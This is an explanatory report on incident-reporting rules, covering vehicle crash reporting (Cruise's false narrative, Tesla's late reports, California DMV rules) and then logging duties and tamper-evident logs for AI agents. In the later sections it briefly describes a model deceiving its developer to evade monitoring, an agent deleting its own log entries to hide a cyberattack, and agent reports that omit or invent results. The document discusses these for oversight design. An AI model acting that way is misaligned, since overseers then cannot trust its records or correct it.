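In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, ordered makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Serious crashes had to be reported within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). Until then, the agency's sources of timely crash notifications had been limited and inconsistent across manufacturers, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains. NHTSA wanted to use the reports to find defects and check whether companies were recalling unsafe vehicles when they should.

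NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and 2025. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers self-driving systems (Level 3 and above) and Level 2 driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot.

| Result of the crash | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Self-driving and Level 2 | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
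| A vehicle needs towing | Self-driving only | Five days after the company learns of the crash |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and some cheaper crashes | Self-driving only | The 15th of the following month |

The order leaves companies less room for interpretation than California's disengagement rule did. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the software switched off just before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car's self-driving system shut down in California, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a sign. A tiny rounding error had triggered the shutdown, according to the California State Assembly's briefing. A car can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything, if its braking or steering contributed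 to another vehicle's collision.

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a news report, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. A company therefore can't delay a report until it finishes investigating. But if it never notices a crash, the deadline does not start to run.

NHTSA publishes most of what companies submit, but companies may ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written narrative of the crash. If NHTSA withholds the narrative, witnesses cannot compare the company's account with their own.

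NHTSA presented the 2025 changes as a way to cut paperwork. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety". Mondaq's *NHTSA To Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements For Automated Driving* reports that the previous version was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA had announced plans for a permanent rule. The 2025 version runs for three years, into 2028.

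According to the Assembly's briefing, self-driving companies reported 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths between 2021 and June 2026. The accuracy of these figures depends on the companies' reports.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light when a hit-and-run driver struck her and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

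A human driver caused the first impact, but Cruise's software caused the dragging by pulling the car over, which is usually sensible after a crash because it clears the road. Other cars running the same software probably shared this fault, so NHTSA needed to know about it quickly.

U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out what Cruise told the agency.

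| When | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Was the dragging included? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, morning | A spoken summary on a video call | No |
| The same call | A video of the crash | That part did not play, because of technical difficulties |
| 3 October, afternoon | The written report due within one day | No |
| 3 October | A copy of the video | Yes |
| Ten days after the crash | A follow-up report | No |

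The order in force at the time required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The dragging was a post-crash detail, so leaving it out made the report false even if every sentence in it was true. NHTSA received a report that looked complete, so this was falsification rather than omission.

Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video, so an official who watched it to the end and read the narrative could have seen on the first day that they did not match. The video is also the best argument that Cruise was not trying to hide the dragging completely. But the company did not correct the narrative when it had another chance ten days after the crash, and it later admitted to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

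State officials may have seen less of the video. The Assembly's briefing refers to claims that Cruise misrepresented the crash to the California DMV by pausing playback before the dragging. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The briefing uses both "revoked" and "suspended", but "suspended" is correct because Cruise could still have regained the permits, although it never did.

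### What the false report cost

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November the company agreed to pay a further $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. Under this deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise must run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If it breaks the agreement within three years, prosecutors can revive the charge. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, separately fined Cruise $112,500.

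Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating. It had published the findings of an internal investigation, shared some privileged documents and made sure the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

The suspension mattered far more than the fines. Without the permits, Cruise could not run its driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the company, and the robotaxi service never returned. The false report was probably not the only reason, since Cruise had had other incidents that summer, but the dispute over what it had disclosed contributed to the loss of its permits. A rival deciding how much to disclose would worry more about losing its own permits than about $2 million in federal fines.

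### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). It had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning about the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others over time (NHTSA, 2025). The company blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

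NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, listed about 120 crash reports that might have been late. NHTSA asked when Tesla first learned of each crash and what its employees did to discover it. Some reports gave the source of Tesla's knowledge only as "Internal Data Process Review", which does not explain who found the crash or when.

The deadline for reporting a crash starts when the company has notice of it, so a report filed six months after a crash can still be on time. If a broken data link kept Tesla from learning about a crash until the sixth month, a report filed the next day would meet the deadline, but the same report would be almost six months late if an employee had received the data in the first week. Most of the evidence of when Tesla had notice is in its own systems. The rule also gives a company only a weak reason to maintain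 the systems that detect crashes, although neglecting them would deprive it of information it needs to improve its software.

Complaints and lawsuits can help check companies' crash reports because customers and injured people write them. NHTSA's September letter mentioned allegations that Tesla had not reported some crashes that customers had told it about. In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped its demand for a full list of these crashes and instead asked what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges something that the car's data does not support. The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that, according to a news headline, the company blamed on a drunk driver.

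The answer to the question about complaints could matter more than the delays. The order can require a report based on an unverified allegation alone. If Tesla reports only the crashes that its own data confirms, a fault in that data could leave NHTSA unaware of a crash even when the victim has told the company about it.

Tesla could face much larger fines than Cruise paid. The maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, fines for 120 reports each filed 60 days late would total about $200 million, so the cap would apply. But NHTSA has not found that Tesla broke the order, and it rarely needs to seek the maximum. Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025, and there is no public sign that the agency has since closed the inquiry or imposed a fine.

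### All or nothing

California's problem with Cruise was the lack of a moderate penalty. In August 2023, days after the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours, the company's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to choose between leaving every car on the road and stopping the service.

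The DMV seldom used its power. The Assembly's briefing lists only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, that the DMV had acted against since it first authorised self-driving cars. The list omits Kaizr, whose permit the DMV suspended in 2021 over a missing disengagement report.

An all-or-nothing penalty can also make a false report more attractive. Suppose a company has a permit worth $100 million and would lose it by honestly reporting a bad crash. If it files a false report and the regulator finds out, the company loses the permit and pays $2 million in fines. If the chance of discovery is q, the company loses $100 million by telling the truth and an average of $102q million by lying, so lying is cheaper unless q is above about 98%.

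Now suppose the regulator revokes permits only when companies lie, and responds to an honest report with a temporary fleet cut that costs the company $5 million. Lying is then cheaper only if q is below about 5%. Real companies can't be sure how a regulator will react, and an honest report often leads to no penalty. Even so, the example shows how milder penalties for unsafe driving can help harsher penalties for false records deter lying.

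The rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 give it these intermediate options. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, roads, hours and speed, and the weather in which its cars drive. It can also require a test driver in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. The DMV can also act against a company that does not answer a preliminary request for information about an incident.

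### What companies now report

The same rules abolished disengagement reports, which the California DMV concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). Companies must now report several narrower events. The Assembly's briefing explains which permits each reporting requirement applies to.

| Report | Testing permits | Deployment permits |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, in the federal format | Yes | Yes |
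| System failures | Yes | Yes |
| Immobilisations of driverless cars | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | No |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes |

Companies with deployment permits used to send the DMV crash data voluntarily. The new rules require them to keep reporting crashes in the same format even if NHTSA withdraws its order. A December 2025 draft required system-failure reports monthly during driverless testing and quarterly after deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The disengagement reports had been annual.

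A system failure is a malfunction that stops the self-driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company reports it when a test driver takes over in response. Companies no longer report the routine takeovers that filled the old reports, so test drivers are under less pressure to wait before taking control.

The new rules may also leave out important events. Suppose a car fails to slow for a cyclist, and the test driver grabs the wheel and brakes in time. If the company finds that the software misjudged the cyclist's path but nothing malfunctioned, it may decide there was no system failure. The braking would not be reportable either, because the car was no longer driving itself. With no crash and no stranded car, the incident might not appear in any of the new reports. The old rule would have covered it, because safety required the driver to take over.

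The DMV could reduce this problem by stating that a dangerous misjudgement counts as a malfunction. The definition includes cases in which a system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the DMV could interpret those words broadly.

### Immobilised cars

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. The fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

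The DMV now requires a report whenever a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it in person or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stopped, the speed limit, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Previously, the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly's briefing.

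The definition could still miss much of what happened in December. According to the briefing, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that waits at a dark traffic signal for ten minutes and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition, however much traffic it held up. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7* also distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car, from a remote assistant, who gives it advice or a new goal. If an assistant gets a stranded car moving, the company apparently has nothing to report. A rule that counted every stop in a traffic lane that lasted more than a set number of minutes would be harder to avoid, but it would also count cars stuck in ordinary traffic.

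San Francisco had wanted better data on these stops for years. In January 2023 its county transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city, citing emergency calls about cars that had blocked lanes for anything from minutes to hours. The city believed these calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most happened late at night when few people were around to report them. When the DMV revised its draft rules, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, supported the extra detail in immobilisation reports but raised concerns about other parts of the draft.

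The DMV could also compare the stops a company reports with the blocked streets recorded in city dispatchers' call logs. Unlike a disengagement, a car stopped across a bus lane is visible to people outside the company.

### The braking threshold

Hard braking is worth recording because other drivers may rear-end a car that brakes unexpectedly. A study cited in the Assembly's briefing found that 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for braking too hard and closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled the software.

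The rule requires a company to report an event if the car was driving itself on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, braked at more than 5 metres per second squared (m/s²) for at least half a second, and lost at least 3 metres per second (m/s) of speed by doing so. The examples below assume constant deceleration, so the speed a car loses is its deceleration multiplied by the time it brakes.

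| Deceleration | Time | Speed lost | Speed limit | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 seconds | 3 m/s (7 mph) | 40 mph | Yes |
| 4.9 m/s² | 2 seconds | 9.8 m/s (22 mph) | 40 mph | No, the braking is too gentle |
| 9 m/s² | 0.4 seconds | 3.6 m/s (8 mph) | 40 mph | No, the braking is too short |
| 9 m/s² | 1 second | 9 m/s (20 mph) | 25 mph | No, the speed limit is too low |

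The car in the second row loses more than three times as much speed as the car in the first, but its company does not have to report the slowdown. This is reasonable if the aim is to find sudden braking, since a driver behind has more time to react when a car slows over two seconds. But it makes the reports less useful for measuring how often a car gets into trouble, because a car may need to lose 22 miles per hour because it noticed a hazard late.

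A company could lower its count of braking reports by programming its cars to brake at no more than 4.9 m/s² where possible. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour stops in about 34 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². At 4.9 m/s² it needs about 41 metres, and it is still moving at about 19 miles per hour after 34 metres. The gentler braking would avoid a braking report, but the car would hit a pedestrian standing at that point.

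Engineers have to decide how hard a car should brake when its software isn't sure whether an object is a plastic bag or a child. A public count of hard braking would give them a reason to choose a gentler setting. No sensible company would do the same for clear emergencies, because a crash would harm it far more than an entry in a report.

A company could also do more of its testing on streets with speed limits below 35 miles per hour, where it does not have to report hard braking. Unless its mileage reports separate those streets from faster roads, its reported rate of hard braking per mile would fall even though the cars drove no better. Moving cars from testing to deployment also reduces the hard braking a company has to report. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, but it does not have to report hard braking during its commercial service.

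The numerical test prevents the most common form of gaming under the old rule, which was to leave out events by calling them precautionary or unimportant, as Apple did with most of its disengagements. The test does not depend on why the car braked, so a company engineer and a DMV investigator with the same sensor data should reach the same answer. The company must also report the location, the type of object that triggered the braking and the speed lost, which an investigator could use to spot a street where cars keep braking unnecessarily.

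A company can reduce hard braking by making its cars safer. For example, a car that spots a hazard earlier can brake gently and still slow down in time. The DMV can't tell such a car from one that brakes too weakly by counting hard-braking events alone, but crash reports may help. If hard braking falls while crashes per mile rise, the DMV should ask whether the company has changed its braking settings.

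### Police notices

Before 2026, California police could not cite a driverless car for breaking a traffic law, because they had to issue the citation to a licensed driver. In one case, a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno, who could not cite it. Under a 2024 law, an officer who sees a violation can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer.

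The notice restores direct observation by an official, which regulators give up when they rely on records. An officer who watches a car run a red light doesn't need the company to decide whether the event was a system failure. Officers see only a tiny share of all driving, but a company cannot choose which share, and the DMV can ask it for video and sensor data from the incident.

The Assembly's briefing gives 1 January 2026 as the date the notices began, but a Los Angeles Times report, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), gives 1 July. July is more likely, because the DMV did not adopt the notice form until late April.

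The officer's observation still reaches the DMV through the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to pass on a notice, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority because the car appeared dangerous. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the Assembly's briefing, it is unclear how they could check that the manufacturer had submitted the notice. A company that lost or withheld a notice might therefore go undetected. The state could fix this cheaply by having police send each notice to the DMV as well.

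The notices also carry no set penalty. The DMV told the Los Angeles Times that it would review each one, decide whether the company needed to fix anything, and restrict or suspend its permit if the company could not correct the problem or kept breaking the law. A human driver who runs a red light pays a fine even if they never run another. But a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a robotaxi company, whereas a software correction can change how every car in its fleet behaves. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, one speaker argued that it did not matter whether the notice was a fine or "just some bookkeeping", because "the point is what happens".

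### Companies and safety advocates

Companies had urged the DMV to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, arguing that routine takeovers were a burden to report and revealed little about safety. They had a good case, but the change also means they no longer have to publish an unflattering number. Self-driving truck companies had a larger reason to welcome the rules, which opened California to self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds. In *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026), Daniel Goff of Kodiak AI said the rules allow "innovation to proceed" while ensuring strong state oversight. Waymo had already said its cars were closely overseen and its system was designed to follow the rules of the road.

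California's rules still set no standard for how well a car must drive, and safety advocates want minimum requirements as well as reports. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for such requirements, 81% of Americans said they were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll measures public opinion rather than risk.

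The rules come closest to such a standard in their permit conditions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. Fifty thousand miles can reveal frequent faults but is far too few to measure the risk of death, so the DMV has to rely mostly on the safety case. It asks companies to describe their evidence rather than submit all of it, because the full material may be long and highly technical. The DMV may consult outside experts, but they too will start from the company's description.

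## Logging duties for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent should be easier to record than a truck driver or a mechanic, because it acts by sending messages to other software, and a program that passes on each message can also save a copy. But as of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, required companies to keep such records for agents in general.

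### One payment in an action log

The software around an agent writes the action log while the agent works. The log is separate from the agent's own report of what it did, which may be inaccurate. For example, a company's agent might receive a cleaning firm's invoice for €4,800 and pay the wrong amount.

| Time | Entry | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Instruction to pay this week's invoices, with the agent's identifier and model version | An employee; the software adds the identifier and version |
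| 9:00:04 | Tool call: open the invoice. Result: €4,800 and an account number | The agent; the filing system |
| 9:00:09 | Reasoning text: the amount matches the order, and payments above €1,000 need approval | The AI model |
| 9:00:12 | Permission check: no payment until a manager approves | The software |
| 9:14:30 | Approval of €4,800 | The manager |
| 9:14:33 | Tool call: pay €8,400. Result: a payment reference | The agent; the bank |
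| 9:14:36 | Final message: "Invoice paid" | The AI model |

The agent swapped two digits and overpaid by €3,600. The final message doesn't reveal the error, but the log narrows down the cause. The agent read the right amount and the manager approved it. The mistake first appears in the payment call, which the permission software allowed because it checked for an approval without comparing the amounts. If the log had named the tools but left out the amounts, the entries would have looked the same as those for a correct payment.

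The details an investigator needs depend on the failure. If the invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to use a different bank account, the investigator would need the full text the agent read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes and reasoning text, including plans the agent rejected. Compliance guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds the person who authorised the action and the sensitivity of the data. It also recommends writing each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing the record at the end.

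Agents can also pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible. The example record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the requesting agent's identity, the permissions it used, the outcome, and a reference to the task the request came from. If the invoice agent had asked a separate payment agent to send the money, an investigator could follow these references back to the employee's instruction.

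*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight, and that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture these. In the example, the log shows that someone approved the payment from the manager's account, but not whether the manager looked at the invoice. Similarly, an inspector's signature at SabreTech did not mean that anyone had capped the oxygen generators.

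### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, comes closest to imposing a logging duty on agents. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act's record-keeping rule, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and oversee its operation.

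Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers (which develop a system or sell it under their own name) and deployers (the organisations that use it) must keep the logs under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, last at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

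These articles cover agents only by interpretation. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that sends payments easily fits that definition, but it is harder to say whether its use is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Neither annex covers paying a company's invoices, so the invoice agent would probably not need a log, though it probably would if the company used it to screen job applicants.

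Whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company selling a general office agent could describe it in a way that avoids the high-risk uses. An employer that used it to screen job applicants anyway might take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Even for a high-risk agent, reading "events" to include each tool call is an interpretation, though it is hard to see how anyone could monitor an agent without records of those calls.

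These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in June the EU Council gave final approval to a package of amendments, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, on which most agents run, have applied since August 2025, but they do not include Article 12.

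### Standards that are not finished

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has adopted for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of these standards, including one on logging. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted emergency measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026, but by October only one, on quality management, had appeared.

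The draft European logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026. It lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first duties begin. Under the draft, an Article 12 log must let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked as the version placed on the market should, and stayed within its intended purpose. A log for an invoice agent could arguably meet that test without recording every amount, because an agent that overpays an invoice is still within its intended purpose of paying invoices.

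Two details of the draft would help investigators. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that did not happen, such as an approval that never came. And if a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause, which may take much longer than six months. The investigators of the missing door plug bolts came too late to use Boeing's factory video.

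The draft's general examples of events include sensor readings and changes in accuracy or security status, so a company would have to work out how they apply to an agent's tool calls. The draft also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). In an earlier draft of that standard, summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the system's normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention each trigger a log entry. For errors, the log must include what failed, any retries, and whether the system alerted a person.

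### California's SB 53

California requires developers to report serious incidents, but not to keep action logs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier" models, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

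The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

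A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, so an overpaid invoice falls far below the threshold.

The fourth kind does not require anyone to be hurt, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. It could cover an agent that deleted entries from its own log to hide an attempted cyberattack. But the law refers to models, not agents, so whether it does is also a matter of interpretation. An agent running on a model below the computing threshold falls outside the reporting duty.

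As with Tesla's crash reports, the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a developer with poor logs might report long after the incident, or never, without missing the deadline. The report can be brief, giving only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead about whether they follow their published safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

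An altered log that stays in a company's files may not count as a statement. It might become part of one if the company used it to support a false account of an incident. The wartime price-control law in the Shapiro case was broader because it made missing records and false entries offences in themselves.

### From robot recorders to agent identifiers

Researchers proposed recorders for autonomous machines well before these laws. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This recorder would continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant data on its internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and who was responsible.

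A recorder can be installed in a robot's body, but a software agent may run on one company's servers, use a second company's model and act through a third company's website, so someone has to decide who keeps the log. Outsiders also need a way to connect an action with the agent behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three measures for this: activity logs, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers.

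An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions, such as a line of data in its request to a bank. It can show only that an AI agent is involved, or it can identify the particular agent. It can also link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's permissions, its user, its developer and the results of safety tests on the underlying system. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator that hears about an agent running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card and ask the company that operates the agent to investigate or shut the agent down.

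Identifiers are useful only if they are hard to fake. Triton Logistics logged hours under an invented co-driver, and a dishonest company could similarly label one agent's actions as another's. Chan and colleagues suggest that unique identifiers may need cryptographic methods to prove where an agent comes from.

They also propose that both the company running an agent and the providers of the tools it uses keep logs. This may be their most valuable idea for enforcement, because each log can be checked against the other. In the invoice example, the bank has its own record of an €8,400 payment, so an auditor with that record would notice if the company changed its log to €4,800. The bank's record would not include the agent's reasoning or the manager's approval, so the method works only for actions that reach an outside party.

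Chan and colleagues called for more research before anyone required the measures they proposed. One gap is that people can download some models and run agents on their own computers, with no company able to keep a log. Companies that rent out computing power could watch for very large operations of this kind, but would probably miss small ones.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes visibility into AI agents as a priority for developers and regulators, partly because they need it to judge whether their other measures work, but finds that it remains limited. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends linking each action to the events that led to it and labelling log entries with the agent's role, such as researcher or programmer. It also reports that organisations are exploring logs that nobody can alter.

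### How a tamper-evident log works

A company that stores its own log can usually edit it. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it lets others detect the change. The usual method relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short value. Each entry gets a value that depends on the entry itself and on the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, and h(i) is the value stored with it. Because each value is used to compute the next, changing one entry changes every value from that point on.

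In a toy version, H multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 0, and the entries are three amounts from the invoice log, in hundreds of euros. Suppose someone later changes the approval from €4,800 to €8,400 to make the overpayment look authorised.

| Entry | Original amount | Original value | Altered amount | Recalculated value |
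|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2. Approval | 48 | 93 | 84 | 32 |
| 3. Payment | 84 | 56 | 84 | 17 |

For example, the original value for the approval is 93, the remainder of 7 × 48 + 48 = 384. If the person changes only the amount, the stored 93 no longer matches the entry. But someone with full control of the log can also replace 93 and 56 with 32 and 17, and the altered log will pass every internal check.

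The change is detectable only if someone outside the company already holds the original final value, 56. An auditor who recalculates the chain and gets 17 can then tell that the log has changed. Real hash functions produce far longer values than those in this example, and there is no known practical way to construct a different log that ends in the same value.

A customer, an auditor or a regulator could hold the last value, and wouldn't need to see the log until there was a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, a shared database that no single company can easily rewrite. With a hash chain, the Triton investigators could have compared one short value to detect that the data had changed, but they would still have needed the earlier copy to see that the change was to the licence number.

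The protection starts only when the value leaves the company. If the company sends it once a day, at midnight, an employee can rewrite the afternoon's entries at 11 pm and recalculate the chain. Sending it after every entry would close this gap, but would add traffic and might slow the agent.

A hash chain also does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software recorded a payment of €4,800 when the agent had sent €8,400, the chain would preserve the false figure. It does not show that the log is complete either. Deleting an old entry breaks the chain, but an action that the software never recorded leaves no gap. An employee could switch off logging for one task, or run the agent through a second program that keeps no log.

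Entries can go missing by accident too. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, most research has focused on making logs unchangeable. The paper instead examines whether logs stay complete and fast when a system is busy. To find missing entries, an auditor again needs an outside record, such as a bank statement showing a payment that isn't in the log.

### Privacy, secrecy and cost

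An agent's log can contain almost anything the agent reads. If an agent sorts someone's email, a full log includes the email. Chan and colleagues warn that as people hand more of their lives to agents, information about the agents becomes information about the people, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Business customers also worry about logging, and some AI providers offer them a service without it.

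They propose collecting detailed logs only where the risk justifies it, and limiting who can read them. Researchers might see only totals, while an investigator who needs a named person's records would have to show a compelling reason, possibly to an independent adjudicator. Real-time monitoring is another option. A filter can stop a suspicious payment without storing the data it checks, but if it misses one, an investigator has little to examine.

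Privacy law can also conflict with tamper evidence, because deleting personal data from a log breaks the hash chain. A company can avoid this by building the chain from a hash of each entry. It can then delete an entry's text but keep its hash, and an auditor can still verify the rest of the log. The auditor could not read the deleted entry, so the company shouldn't be free to choose which entries to delete.

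Instructions and reasoning text in the logs may reveal how a company built its product. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for logs would protect the company's secrets from competitors and keep the evidence available to a regulator with the power to demand it.

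Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) acknowledges. The draft adds that developers cannot fully know what is worth recording until the system is in use. This is a good reason to record more at first and cut back later, since nobody can recover an entry the software did not make.

Storing logs probably costs less than having people review them. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and each log takes up one megabyte. Six months of logs would fill about 1.8 terabytes and cost around $36 a month to store, at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Reviewing one day's logs at two minutes each would take 333 hours, a day's work for about 42 people.

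The company could review a random 1% instead, which would take one person a little over three hours a day. If ten of the 10,000 tasks went wrong each day, each day's sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and 30 days of samples would have about a 95% chance. Sampling would therefore usually reveal a recurring fault, provided the reviewer recognised it, but a single disastrous action would probably go unread. An AI model could read every log for much less than 42 salaries, but the company would then have to trust that model's judgement as well.

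## Whether AI agents' records can be trusted, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent can leave three records of a job: the action log written by the software around it, its own report of what it did, and the reasoning text that the underlying AI model often writes before acting. A company may keep all three in one file, as in the example of the invoice agent that paid €8,400 instead of €4,800, but they are not equally reliable.

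| Record | Who or what writes it | In the invoice example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software around the agent | A call to the bank to pay €8,400 | The software misses an action, or someone changes the log |
| Agent's report | The AI model, after the work | "Invoice paid" | The model leaves out a problem or invents a result |
| Reasoning text | The AI model, before or during the work | The amount matches the order | The text omits something that influenced the model |

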